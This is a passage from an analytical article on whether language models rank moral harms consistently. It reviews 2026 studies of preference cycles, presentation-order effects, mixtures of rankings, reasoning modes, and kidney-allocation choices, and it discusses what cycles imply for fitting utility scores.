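The last column counts groups of three violations whose majorities form a cycle. Each choice set contains 35 groups of three, and a single cycle is enough to fail the majority test.

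Passing 36 of 60 sets is much better than chance, since only 0.24% of the possible patterns of 21 choices are transitive. But most of the rankings were weak, because few of the orders were near-certain. DeepSeek, for example, had a majority order in nine sets and a near-certain order in none.

The mixture results are harder to interpret. The probabilities are exact, so a set that misses the inequality by one percentage point fails just as a very inconsistent set does. Llama's one near-certain set failed this test. Only 13 sets passed, so drawing from several rankings seldom explains the choices exactly, but the test doesn't measure how far off that explanation is.

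### The same pair in reverse

Presentation order caused more inconsistency than cycles did. Reversing which violation came first changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented one, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level. Some changes were trivial. At the highest severity level, for example, GPT-5.2 only swapped sanctity and authority, which were adjacent in its ranking. GPT-5.2 was the most stable model, giving the same result in both orders at three of the six levels.

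Other changes were drastic. At the highest level, Grok ranked the man confining his wife as the worst violation and the ambassador's joke as the least bad, but the two swapped places when the presentation was reversed. This second ranking passed all three tests, so Grok's choice on every pair matched it with at least 90% probability.

A model that prefers one position can pass every transitivity test without comparing the situations. Suppose a model always picks the situation shown first, and the researcher draws pairs from a fixed list, showing the earlier item first. The model's choices will then match the order of the list, and showing the later item first will reverse the ranking.

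Mazeika and colleagues interpret such position effects as indifference, and one of their examples supports this well. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever option came first, but it consistently picked the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when the amount was $1,000. This interpretation doesn't make Grok's answers much better, though, because a model that is indifferent between confining a wife and joking about Americans is a poor judge of harm.

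### What averaging hides

Researchers often average a model's answers before ranking harms. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 choice sets, four of the five models passed both the majority and mixture tests. All four ranked physical care violations worst and loyalty violations least bad. Wasson and colleagues call this ranking an aggregation artefact because it appears even for Gemini, although none of Gemini's separate choice sets fitted a mixture.

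This is expected, because the average of several mixtures of orders is also a mixture of orders. Averaging can therefore create a fit where the separate sets had none, but if every set fits, the average does too. However, averaging sets that each have a majority order can produce a cycle. For example, if P(x, y), P(y, z) and P(x, z) are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another, each set has a majority order, but the averages of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45 form a cycle. Llama 4's averaged choices contained 11 cyclic triples out of 35, although none of its separate sets had more than five.

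Wasson and colleagues also write that the averaged rankings matched none of the separate ones. This is true of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but in their detailed results GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is the same as its ranking at the fourth severity level, in both presentation orders.

"Artefact" may also be too strong a word. The six levels use different descriptions, so there is no reason to expect the same ranking at each. Human raters scored the severity of every description, and their scores, averaged across the levels, rank the violations in this order: physical care, sanctity, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty. The averaged ranking for GPT-5.2 and Gemini is the same except that liberty and emotional care are swapped. Averaging may have cancelled out the position effects and left a weak but real sensitivity to severity.

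That still doesn't make the averaged ranking a good guide to single decisions. A dispatcher who asks a model about two calls gets a single answer, which may depend on how the question is worded and which call is mentioned first.

### Why cycles looked rarer in 2025

In early 2025, Mazeika and colleagues reported how often sampled groups of three outcomes formed a cycle. The rate fell below 1% in the largest models they tested. This result is closer to the 2026 study's 24 failures in 60 sets than it appears, because the models in that study had a rate of 1.9% by the same measure, and GPT-5.2 had a rate of 0.5%. Choosing by coin toss would produce a rate of 25%.

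Even a low rate of cycles can leave many sets with at least one, because each set contains 35 groups of three. If cycles were scattered independently, a rate of 1.9% would leave about 52% of the sets without one, and a rate of 1% would leave 70%. The 500 outcomes in the 2025 study form about 20.7 million groups of three, so even a rate of 0.1% would mean some 20,000 cycles. *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* (Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter, 2015), a commentary on an experiment with people, objected to a numerical index of intransitivity because it was not based on a model of choice, and reclassified the participants with the majority and mixture tests. Both kinds of measure are useful for AI systems, because the rate shows how often a ranking will mislead and the test shows whether a ranking fits at all.

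The outcomes also differed. The 2025 list ran from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, so many comparisons were easy. In the 2026 study, moral violations within a severity level usually differed by no more than about one point on a five-point scale, making near-ties, and therefore cycles, more likely. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both presentation orders before looking for cycles, while Wasson and colleagues kept the orders apart. But the 2026 averages combine results across severity levels and presentation orders, so they don't show how much order alone contributes.

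### Models that reason first

Wasson and colleagues turned reasoning off in every model because they couldn't extract token probabilities after a model had reasoned. This is probably the study's most serious limitation, since a model's first token can differ from the answer it would reach in a full response. The need for probabilities also ruled out Claude, which doesn't provide them. The researchers used human judgments of how severe each harm is and which principle each description violates, without checking that the models would agree.

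Some evidence suggests that reasoning improves consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a test by Tak and colleagues of whether language models satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which include transitivity. The models widely violated the axioms, but those that used more reasoning tokens complied substantially better.

Language models can rank harms inconsistently even after reasoning. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open models which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. The people differed in features such as age, profession and whether they were crossing legally. For reasoning models, they recorded the choice made after the reasoning. GPT-OSS 20B preferred to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but it strongly preferred to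 sacrifice the old woman over the athlete.

The main test uses a stricter condition, strong transitivity. If a model chooses x over y 60% of the time and y over z 90% of the time, it must choose x over z at least 90% of the time. All seven models violated this condition more than chance would explain, even when the prompt and presentation order stayed fixed. In the car dilemmas, the average excess shortfall ranged from 2.6 percentage points for GPT-OSS 20B to 9.2 for OLMo 3 7B Think. Both are reasoning models, so reasoning alone doesn't predict how well a model does.

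Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single noisy score can explain the choices. That conclusion is too strong, because such a score implies strong transitivity only if the noise is the same for every option. In Thurstone's full model, which Mazeika and colleagues used, an option with a very noisy score might win only 70% of its comparisons with each of two others, even if one of those two beats the other 99% of the time. The cycle among the athlete, the executive and the old woman is better evidence against a single score, since Thurstone's model can't produce a majority cycle even with unequal noise.

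Chawla and colleagues also fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, each with its own scores and some chance of choosing at random. The mixture often predicted unseen choices better than a single set of scores did, especially in the car dilemmas. This is compatible with the 13 passes out of 60 on the exact test. A Bradley–Terry model is itself a mixture of orders, and so is any combination of such models, so the new model can fail that test and still be closer to the truth than a single set of scores.

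Several rankings in one model may reflect different values or confusion about the facts. In human answers to the dilemmas, the largest component, with 59% of the weight, prioritized children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, prioritized doctors and executives. Those look like different values. But the language models' answers to questions with a correct answer also required several components. One component for DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver as the third-largest of 50 American cities, and another ranked it 41st.

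A cleaner test of reasoning would hold the model's weights fixed and change only the reasoning mode. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) uses this design with five model families and 100 moral scenarios. The same design, applied to complete sets of pairwise comparisons, would show whether reasoning creates a ranking.

### Consistent but rigid choices about kidneys

A model can also have an orderly ranking and still combine harms in a way that few people would. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026; first released in June 2025) compared language models with people on who should receive a single available kidney. In one experiment, patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and were either healthy or had skin cancer in remission, which makes eight patients and 28 pairs. The experiment used answers from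 289 people and 30 runs of each model.

People and models agreed on the two highest-ranked and two lowest-ranked patients, but not on the order of those in between. People generally put age before drinking, though they might choose the older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had a history of cancer. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

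Dickerson and colleagues liken this to lexical priority. The pattern fits, but with only two values per attribute the experiment can't distinguish strict priority from a large weight. If youth is worth 4 points, light drinking 2 and good health 1, adding up the points also favors the younger patient every time. To tell the two apart, researchers could shrink the age gap and test whether DeepSeek still prefers a heavy drinker of 30 to a light drinker of 31.

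The priorities also depended on the conversation history and the order of the patients. The models normally saw their earlier questions and answers, as the human participants would remember theirs. Without that history, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped putting drinking first and always chose the younger patient. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro picked whoever was listed as Patient A when choosing between a young heavy drinker and an older light drinker in the same health. In a separate set of 14 choices, swapping the patients' positions changed five of Claude 3.5 Haiku's preferences, one of DeepSeek-R1's and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. It also changed only one of GPT-4o's, even though GPT-4o doesn't reason before answering.

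When the models could flip a coin to choose between patients, they almost never did, while people did so across most of the scenarios. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the coin flip more often than the other models, but still much less often than people. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference overall. People therefore have a way of marking options as incomparable, or at least too close to call, that the models rarely use.

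Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people and tested them on later decisions by the same people. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, rose from 58% to 77% accuracy on choices between two patients, and from 45% to 66% when a coin flip was also an option. A small decision tree, which is a set of simple rules, did about as well when trained on the same data, scoring 78% and 64%.

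Fine-tuning taught the models to express indecision but not when to do so. More than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. Part of this error may be unavoidable because the prompt described the patients but not the person deciding, and two people can respond differently to the same pair.

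### What a cycle rules out

A cycle is evidence against every representation that gives outcomes one fixed order. A plain or lexical ranking must get at least one of the comparisons in the cycle wrong. A scalar utility must too, because an interval scale contains a ranking and adds further requirements. Evidence of cycles is therefore no reason to prefer ordinal representations to scalar ones.

When a model's choices between harms form a cycle, learned scores are riskier than an explicit ranking because the fitting procedure still returns numbers. If the cycle is evenly balanced, the scores are equal and the model looks indifferent. Researchers therefore need to check for cycles before fitting the scores, separately for each order in which the options are presented.

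When a model has a transitive ranking in each presentation order, a developer could build a partial ranking from only the comparisons on which the two rankings agree, leaving the rest open. The result will always be transitive. For GPT-5.2 at the fourth severity level, this method keeps all 21 comparisons. For Grok at the highest level, it keeps only the judgment that laughing at an amputee is worse than spraying graffiti on a courthouse.

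A mixture of rankings can represent some majority cycles, but a dispatch system that drew one of the rankings at random would treat identical calls differently. This variation might suit a chatbot meant to reflect a range of views, but it would be hard to justify to a patient who received lower priority by chance.

Some cycles may also be deliberate. Limited aggregation, for example, produces a cycle among groups facing death, severe impairment and mild impairment, and a developer who trained that cycle away would also remove the moral view behind it. The seven violations can't be justified this way, because each is a single act, and the morality of confining a wife doesn't depend on whether the description comes first or second.
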